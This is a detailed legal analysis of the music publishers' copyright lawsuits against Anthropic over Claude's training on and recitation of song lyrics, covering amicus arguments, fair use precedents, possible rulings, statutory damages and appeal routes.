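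EFF lists artists who work closely with AI, such as Nettrice Gaskins, whose portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler hangs in San Francisco's airport, and says the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works of this kind. Most of the examples are visual, so they show little about how people write lyrics with Claude. EFF's history of photography is also unreliable. It says the Copyright Office wouldn't register photographs before 1909, but Congress had extended copyright to them in 1865, and the Wilde case, which EFF cites, dates from 1884.

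The camera comparison helps Anthropic with a different issue, namely who makes the copy when Claude recites a song. If the user is the author of what Claude writes, it is easier to argue that the user also makes the copy. That argument doesn't work when the user asked for a new song and Claude reproduced an existing one.

The publishers can make a more modest argument from the purpose of copyright. If songwriters earn less, fewer people may write songs, which copyright is supposed to prevent. But this is a reason to take market harm seriously under the fourth fair use factor, so it still depends on proof that songwriters earn less.

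### Google Books and the memorised song

CCIA and its co-signatories describe training as "non-expressive" copying, meaning that a computer analyses the works and nobody reads them. They compare it to the copying in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google scanned tens of millions of books without permission so that people could find which ones contained a phrase and researchers could track how often writers used a word over time. The Second Circuit held that this was fair use, as it had the year before for HathiTrust, a similar database for university libraries. The groups call training the natural next step. They add that if Anthropic had wanted to hand out lyrics, an ordinary database would have done it with far less computing power.

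Google Books gave its users information about books, while Claude gives its users writing, sometimes of the same kind as the works it was trained on. When the Second Circuit ruled on Google Books, it did not have to consider a tool that could write a novel, so its reasoning supports Anthropic only by analogy.

Describing training as statistical doesn't settle whether Anthropic took expression from the lyrics. A model that learns to predict the next word across billions of pages learns how people use English. But its statistics also contain the lyric of "American Pie" if, at every point in the song, the model gives nearly all the probability to the word Don McLean wrote next.

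AAP, N/MA, STM and Authors Guild support this objection with recent studies of memorisation, including Ahmed and colleagues' work on extracting books from commercial models. The groups conclude that the models store the works themselves, and that "There is nothing transformative about making and storing copies of textual works." The first claim is too broad, since Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. The second is hard to reconcile with *Authors Guild v. Google*, because Google kept a complete scan of every book and still won.

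In *Google Books*, it mattered that readers could get only a little of each book. A search showed at most three snippets, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently blocked parts of every book so that nobody could piece the whole text together. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks and collections of short poems, because one snippet might give readers everything they wanted. Lyrics are very like short poems, so by that standard the versions of Claude that recited all 499 songs to the publishers' investigators fall well outside the ruling.

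A version of Claude that reliably blocks lyrics comes much closer, as Alsup's comparison in *Bartz* suggests. Memorisation therefore undermines the comparison for recited lyrics, and for training only to the extent that Anthropic lets Claude output the memorised songs. Lee and Tushnet seem to accept a similar limit. They say outputs are separate uses provided the developer has put reasonable guardrails in place, a condition that early versions of Claude may not have met.

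EFF is less enthusiastic about guardrails. In a footnote, it suggests that companies have adopted some of them to fend off lawsuits like this one, and that these guardrails may block lawful uses and mislead people about what fair use allows. A stricter filter makes Claude more like Google Books, but if it stops Claude from quoting two lines for a student's essay, it also removes some of the public benefit that Anthropic wants the judge to count.

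### Player pianos, video recorders and Napster

Several briefs argue from the history of other technologies. EFF opens with Sony's first video recorder in 1975, which Hollywood said would ruin the film industry. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court held that viewers could record programmes to watch later, and video sales and rentals later earned the studios a fortune. CCIA and its co-signatories tell a similar story about photocopiers. The music groups instead cite Napster, the file-sharing service. In their 2024 brief, quoted in TorrentFreak's *RIAA Backs AI Copyright Lawsuit Against Anthropic, Sees Similarities with Napster*, they compare Anthropic's rhetoric about progress to that of Napster and Grokster, and argue that shutting Napster down cleared the way for legal services such as Apple's iTunes Store.

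| Technology | Who copied the works | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|
| Player piano | Makers of piano rolls | The Supreme Court held in 1908 that rolls were not copies; in 1909 Congress gave composers a fixed fee for each roll |
| Photocopier | Government medical libraries; later, Texaco | The libraries won in 1973; Texaco lost in 1994 |
| Video recorder | Viewers at home | The Supreme Court found fair use in 1984 |
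| Napster | Users who swapped songs | The Ninth Circuit ruled against Napster in 2001 |
| Google Books | Google | The Second Circuit found fair use in 2015 |

The video recorder is a poor match for training because Sony didn't need to copy any films to build it, whereas Anthropic itself copied the lyrics. The professors also rely on the *Sony* rule that a company isn't liable merely for making a product that has substantial lawful uses. That rule concerns liability for what customers do and doesn't excuse a company's own copying. The publishers have dropped the claims that depend on what customers do.

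The Napster comparison has the opposite weakness, because Napster's users received complete songs. That resembles Claude reciting a lyric but not Claude helping with a spreadsheet. CCIA and its co-signatories leave the Texaco case out of their account of photocopying. Publishers prospered alongside the photocopier partly because they sold licences for photocopying and a court made at least one company respect those licences.

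The player piano may be the most useful precedent, because it threatened music publishers directly. EFF and the professors both cite the composer John Philip Sousa's warnings about mechanical music as an example of needless panic. But Congress responded by making manufacturers pay composers, and the technology survived. EFF can still claim some support from this, since it argues that Congress, not judges, should write new rules for new technologies.

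This history doesn't show how AI will affect songwriters. The film industry survived the video recorder, but American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half in the fifteen years after Napster appeared in 1999, and it kept falling long after Napster closed.

### What the parties had not supplied

Much of the rest of the briefs repeats arguments the parties had already made. Anthropic had argued that musicians write lyrics as artistic expression while it uses them to help Claude understand language, as MediaPost reported. It had also compared Claude's training to a person's reading, according to Konnath (2026), in *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*. The publishers had made the dilution argument and pointed to licensing deals.

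The professors' history of AI research is the most useful addition on the purpose of training. After decades of disappointment, researchers found that models improved predictably as they grew and were trained on more data. Kaplan and colleagues measured this at OpenAI in 2020. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each, and concluded that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in about equal proportion. This meant that the large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size.

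These papers predate the lawsuit and support Anthropic's claim that it wanted as much varied text as possible. The publishers have asked for evidence from the time of the training, and this evidence favors Anthropic. It is not entirely independent, since the 2020 paper's first author, Jared Kaplan, is now Anthropic's chief science officer and swore the declaration that the lyrics were interchangeable with other text. The papers explain why a developer wants a lot of text, but not why that text should include lyrics. If the 499 songs average 300 words each, they total about 150,000 words, a negligible share of even DeepMind's smallest training set.

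EFF argues that if developers needed a licence for everything, only the largest could afford to train a model. Anthropic, valued at $380 billion, is badly placed to make this argument itself. EFF cites a Mozilla Foundation finding that developers used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for at least 64 per cent of the language models published between 2019 and 2023. The archive now exceeds 9.5 petabytes, and no start-up could trace the owners of all those pages. AAP, N/MA, STM and Authors Guild argue instead that licences help small developers by removing the threat of lawsuits. EFF is more convincing about the web as a whole, but its case is weaker for lyrics alone, because a start-up could approach a few large publishers and databases, or leave out the complete songs.

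The book and news groups fill a gap in the publishers' evidence about licensing. Most of the music deals involve companies that make music, while the text deals these groups list include deals with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, which all develop general-purpose models. But many of those text deals may be for showing current news to users. The groups also discuss retrieval, in which software fetches a web page when someone asks a question and the model writes its answer from that page. Newspapers lose readers if those answers are good enough, which is a serious problem for them, but neither motion depends on it.

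The constitutional objection to dilution goes beyond the arguments in news reports of Anthropic's motion. Lee and Tushnet ask the judge to apply constitutional avoidance, the rule that a court choosing between two reasonable readings of a statute should pick the one that raises no serious constitutional doubt. Judges also generally avoid deciding constitutional questions when they can resolve a case on another ground. If the publishers can't connect competing songs to Claude, Judge Lee could rule on that ground and may never need to decide whether the First Amendment limits the fourth factor.

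## How the judge can divide the ruling, and what each outcome would cost

Judge Lee can rule partly for each side. At the all-day hearing on 21 October, she asked how to "slice and dice" the case, Law360 reports. She also said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, and asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that demand for their own songs is under threat.

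The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, according to EconoTimes. That is about 650 a day, though the true total would be larger if Oppenheim counted only the sample of conversations that Anthropic had to hand over. The requests show that people use Claude to write songs, but not that anyone released those songs or would otherwise have paid a songwriter. The daily figure is also far smaller than the nearly 90,000 AI tracks that Deezer alone receives each day. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, argued that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model.

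The court had set 30 October for the remaining disputes over expert evidence. A judge must exclude an expert's opinion if the method behind it is unreliable, and neither side can then use that opinion to support its motion. News reports of the hearing don't name the experts under challenge. Anthropic would probably suffer most from losing its analysis of lyric traffic, while the publishers could manage without their linguist's opinion.

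Law360 reports that at that hearing the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and described an "overarching concern" that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output. She can't rule separately on recited, altered and new lyrics unless she knows which outputs belong in each group.

A judge's remarks at a hearing are some guide to the ruling. In May 2025, Judge Alsup said he was inclined to rule against Anthropic on its initial copying of pirated books but in its favor on training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025). He warned, "Sometimes I say that and change my mind", but a month later he ruled largely that way. Judge Lee's comments are harder to interpret because the first hearing seemed to go well for Anthropic and the second did not. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

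### The possible rulings

The federal rules let a judge grant summary judgment on part of a claim or defence. Even if Judge Lee denies both motions, she can treat particular facts as established, such as who owns the 499 songs, so neither side has to prove them at trial.

| Subject | How the publishers could win | How Anthropic could win | What a jury might have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training copies | The purpose was too close to that of licensed lyrics, or the market harm is clear | The purpose was highly transformative and the harm is unproven or doesn't count | Whether Anthropic trained Claude to supply lyrics; how much income the songs lost |
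| Verbatim lyrics | Anthropic makes the copies, and reciting songs isn't fair use | Users make the copies | How far Anthropic's staff selected or controlled the lyrics Claude gave |
| Altered or mixed lyrics | Claude took protected wording without a good reason | Users make the copies, Claude took too little, or the use was fair | Whether particular answers are substantially similar to particular songs |
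| New lyrics | No infringement to prove; they count only as harm from training | They copy no protected wording, and the harm is unproven or doesn't count | Whether songs written with Claude reduce income from the publishers' songs |

Judge Lee would still decide part of the fair use question if the case went to trial. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court held that juries can resolve disputed facts about fair use, but judges decide whether those facts amount to fair use. The jury might find, for instance, that Anthropic used its reviewers' ratings of lyric answers to train commercial versions of Claude. Judge Lee would then decide how much that finding mattered to fair use.

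That example also suggests a way to divide the training copies. The judge could hold that the initial training on web text was fair use and send the later refinement to trial, because the publishers' best evidence that Anthropic wanted Claude to supply lyrics concerns the refinement. The publishers would then have to show which of their songs Anthropic used at that stage, and there may be far fewer than 499.

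Verbatim lyrics are the category where a jury is least necessary. Nobody seriously doubts that Claude gave the publishers' investigators the lyrics, so the main dispute is over who made those copies. The judge could decide that question as a matter of law unless she thinks the answer depends on what Anthropic's staff did with particular lyrics.

The altered and mixed lyrics are the most likely to need a trial. The Ninth Circuit's test for substantial similarity has two parts. The first compares specific elements of the two works, such as wording and structure, and a judge can apply it. The second depends on an ordinary person's overall impression, and a jury normally decides it. In *Unicolors v. Urban Outfitters* (2017), a case about fabric designs, the Ninth Circuit let a judge rule for the copyright owner without a trial because the designs were almost identical. That reasoning would cover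 a song with one word changed, but not a new verse with two borrowed lines. If the outputs vary that much, a jury might have to compare them one by one.

The simplest split would find the training fair but hold Anthropic liable for lyrics Claude recites. This follows Anthropic's own argument that training and outputs are separate uses. Judge Lee couldn't adopt all of Alsup's reasoning on training, though, because Alsup relied partly on the absence of infringing outputs.

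She could also rule the reverse, holding that the training was unfair because it produced a substitute for licensed lyrics, but that users make the individual copies. These findings are consistent because the copies users make may still be part of the training's effect on the market.

If the judge approved the training because Claude writes useful new text, it would be harder to justify ignoring the songs Claude recites, since both come from the same training. The judge would also need to explain any ruling that a full recitation is fair use but a mash-up of the same song is not.

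### Damages for 499 songs

A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages instead of proving its losses and the infringer's profits. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act sets the usual range at $750 to $30,000 per work and raises the maximum to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began, with a short grace period for new releases.

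Assuming that every song qualifies, the ranges for the publishers' two suits and for BMG's separate suit over 493 compositions are:

| Suit | Works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suit | 499 | $374,250 | $14.97 million | $74.85 million |
| BMG | 493 | $369,750 | $14.79 million | $73.95 million |
| Second suit | 20,000 | $15 million | $600 million | $3 billion |

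The total depends mainly on the number of works infringed, because the statute provides one award per work in a lawsuit, however many times the defendant infringed it. The publishers would get one award for "American Pie" whether Claude recited it to one user or to a million. A jury may still choose a higher figure within the range if the copying was extensive.

Under this rule, a single award covers both the training copy of a song and any recitations of it, so winning on both training and outputs would not raise the $74.85 million maximum. The publishers could lose on training and still seek the full amount if they proved wilful infringement through outputs for all 499 songs.

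Anthropic might try to reduce the number of works by arguing that any songs that came from the same album or songbook count as one, since the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. But the Ninth Circuit considers whether each part has independent economic value, and publishers license songs one at a time, so the argument would probably fail.

Either side can insist that a jury set the amount, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998). In that case, the trial judge had awarded $8.8 million against an owner of television stations for 440 television episodes. After the owner won the right to a jury, the jury awarded $31.68 million.

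Wilfulness would probably be the most important issue in a damages trial. The publishers would have to show that Anthropic knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. They would surely quote Amodei's testimony that it is "against the law" for models to reproduce copyrighted content. For the training copies, Anthropic would have a strong answer: it could say that it reasonably believed the use was fair and that two judges have since found similar training lawful. That answer would be of little help in defending the lyrics Claude recited.

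Even the maximum of $74.85 million would be small for Anthropic, equal to about two days of revenue at the annual rate of nearly $14 billion that the publishers cited in March. The book authors' settlement came to about $3,000 a book. At that rate, 499 songs would come to about $1.5 million.

The DMCA claim could add to the total because it carries separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, rather than each work. One violation for each song would total between $1.25 million and $12.5 million. If a court counted every copy that Claude sent out without the required information, the total would grow with the number of copies, but *Doe v. GitHub* has made the DMCA claim much harder to win.

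An order about Anthropic's models could cost more than the damages. The publishers could ask the judge to forbid further training on their lyrics or to order the destruction of infringing copies, and they might argue that the trained models are such copies. Retraining a leading model would very likely cost more than $74.85 million. But the publishers wouldn't automatically get an injunction if they won, and in March 2025 Judge Lee thought money could make up for lost licence fees. If Anthropic loses on training, a negotiated licence seems likelier than a withdrawn model.

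If Anthropic wins, Judge Lee could also order the publishers to pay its legal fees. In *Fogerty v. Fantasy* (1994), in which a music company had accused the singer John Fogerty of copying one of his own old songs, the Supreme Court held that judges must treat winning defendants and winning copyright owners alike when awarding fees. Judge Lee might still hesitate to award them in a case this novel.

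### The second suit and the pirated songbooks

The second suit involves the larger sum. It began as an attempt to expand the first. In August 2025 the publishers asked to add a claim that Anthropic had downloaded sheet music from pirate sites. They said they had learned of the downloads only from Judge Alsup's July order in *Bartz*, which described Anthropic using BitTorrent to take files from Library Genesis. The publishers said Library Genesis held more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025).

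On 8 October, two days after reviving the publishers' other claims, Judge Lee refused to allow their claim over the downloads. She found that they had not investigated the downloads properly and told them, "I don't see any diligence" (Miller, 2025, *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers*). Her refusal concerned timing and did not decide whether the downloads were lawful, so the publishers could bring the claim in a new case.

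The publishers filed a second suit on 28 January 2026. They accuse Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann of using BitTorrent to take books of lyrics and sheet music from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026). They seek more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. For 20,000 songs, $3 billion is the statutory maximum for wilful infringement, not an estimate of lost income. Suing Amodei and Mann doesn't raise that maximum, because defendants who are jointly responsible for infringing a work share one award.

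The piracy claims are more dangerous for Anthropic than one would expect from the number of songs alone. Judge Alsup refused to excuse the company's pirated library of books even though he ruled that the training was fair use. If Judge Lee followed him, Anthropic could win on training in the first suit and still owe a large sum for piracy in the second.

In August 2026 Anthropic and Amodei each asked the judge to dismiss part of the second suit. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic challenged the claims about outputs and copyright information, but not those about torrenting and training. Amodei challenged only the claim that he had infringed directly by torrenting, not the contributory claim. His lawyers said that the complaint described copying by others in nearly 200 paragraphs but gave no facts showing that he had copied anything himself.

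Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* reports that the publishers called these "thin challenges" to a complaint about "brazen" infringement. On 4 November Judge Lee dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360. The dismissal very probably covered only the claims the two motions had challenged. Anthropic had asked her to reject the output claim permanently, so it got less than it wanted. The publishers appear not to have filed an amended complaint by early December.

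On that reading, the dismissal reduces the damages Anthropic could owe very little, because the publishers can recover only one award per song. The maximum stays the same for any song that the torrenting or training claims also cover. The dismissal helps Amodei more, at least for now. The publishers would need facts about what he personally copied to keep a direct claim against him. After *Cox*, succeeding on the contributory claim would require evidence that he intended others to infringe.

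### BMG and the newer suits

BMG sued Anthropic in March 2026. BMG (2026) alleges that the company scraped lyrics from websites, torrented pirated files, and shared additional copies with the public while torrenting. On 13 October Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss BMG's copyright-information claim and part of its output claim, but did not challenge the claims about training.

The cases could also be divided by when each model was released. In its request concerning BMG's output claim, Anthropic asks the judge to separate Claude models released after the publishers' October 2023 complaint from earlier ones. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic cites the age of BMG's examples and BMG's own statement that later models have stronger guardrails. In the first suit, a division by date could let Judge Lee hold Anthropic responsible for early recitations of lyrics without ruling on current versions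 of Claude. The hearing on the BMG motion is set for 24 February 2027.

More music companies have sued since. Round Hill Music brought a case in the same district, and in August Anthropic asked the court to treat it as related to the three cases before Judge Lee (Anthropic's *Admin. Mot. to Consider if Cases Should Be Related* (2026)). Sony and Warner then sued over songs including "Hallelujah" and "Uptown Funk". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called that complaint "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers, recycling allegations" already before the courts. Another company sued in October, alleging that Anthropic had pirated its songs and removed their copyright information, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*.

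### How the case could reach the Ninth Circuit

How soon either side can appeal depends on how much of the case Judge Lee decides. If Anthropic wins on every claim, she can enter a final judgment and the publishers can appeal at once. If the publishers win everything they asked for, the court would still have to resolve the DMCA claim, the damages and Anthropic's remaining defences, so Anthropic might have to wait a year or more to appeal.

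There are three ways to shorten the wait:

- **An early appeal on a legal question.** Judge Lee would have to certify that the question controls the case, that there is substantial ground for disagreement about it, and that an immediate appeal could speed things up. The Ninth Circuit would then have to agree to hear it.
- **A final judgment on one claim.** She could enter this if she fully resolved the direct infringement claim and saw no reason to delay an appeal. It would be hard to use for training alone, because the publishers put training and outputs in the same claim.
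- **An appeal over an injunction.** If she grants or refuses one, the losing side can appeal without her permission.

*Ross* went to the Third Circuit by the first route. Judge Bibas allowed that appeal in May 2025, writing that "these questions are hard", as the law professor Edward Lee (2025) noted in Senate testimony. The appeals court ruled sixteen months later. Judge Lee could easily find substantial disagreement, because Alsup and Chhabria split over market harm. If she denies both motions and orders a trial, however, neither side could normally appeal until the trial ended.

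On appeal, the Ninth Circuit would decide the legal questions without deferring to the judge's view of fair use. It would ordinarily consider only the evidence the parties had already given her. If the publishers never show in the San Jose court how Claude's lyrics connect to released songs, they can't add that evidence on appeal.

### What the ruling would settle for other developers

Judge Lee's ruling, like those of Alsup and Chhabria, would not bind other judges, but its effect on the other music suits would depend on who won and who is suing. Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a court can stop a defendant from rearguing an issue it has already fully argued and lost, even against a new plaintiff. If a final judgment held that Anthropic makes the copies when Claude recites a song, BMG could ask the court to apply that finding to its own case. If Anthropic won the point, BMG could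 still contest it, because it was not part of the first suit, but the publishers could not reargue it in their second suit.

How much the ruling affects companies such as OpenAI and Google depends on the judge's reasons. A decision that users make the copies would help any company that runs a chatbot. A decision on whether market dilution counts as harm would also affect them all. A finding that the publishers lacked evidence about Claude would help other developers much less, because the next plaintiff could bring better evidence. Developers who used pirated files, or whose models still recite songs, couldn't safely rely on a ruling about scraped web pages and working guardrails.

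Other courts are also moving quickly. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs in the OpenAI litigation on 6 November. Copyright owners filed eight more AI lawsuits that month, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026). A Ninth Circuit decision would matter far more than Judge Lee's because it would bind every federal trial court in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered. Anthropic and the publishers could still prevent such a decision by settling, as Anthropic and the authors did in *Bartz*.
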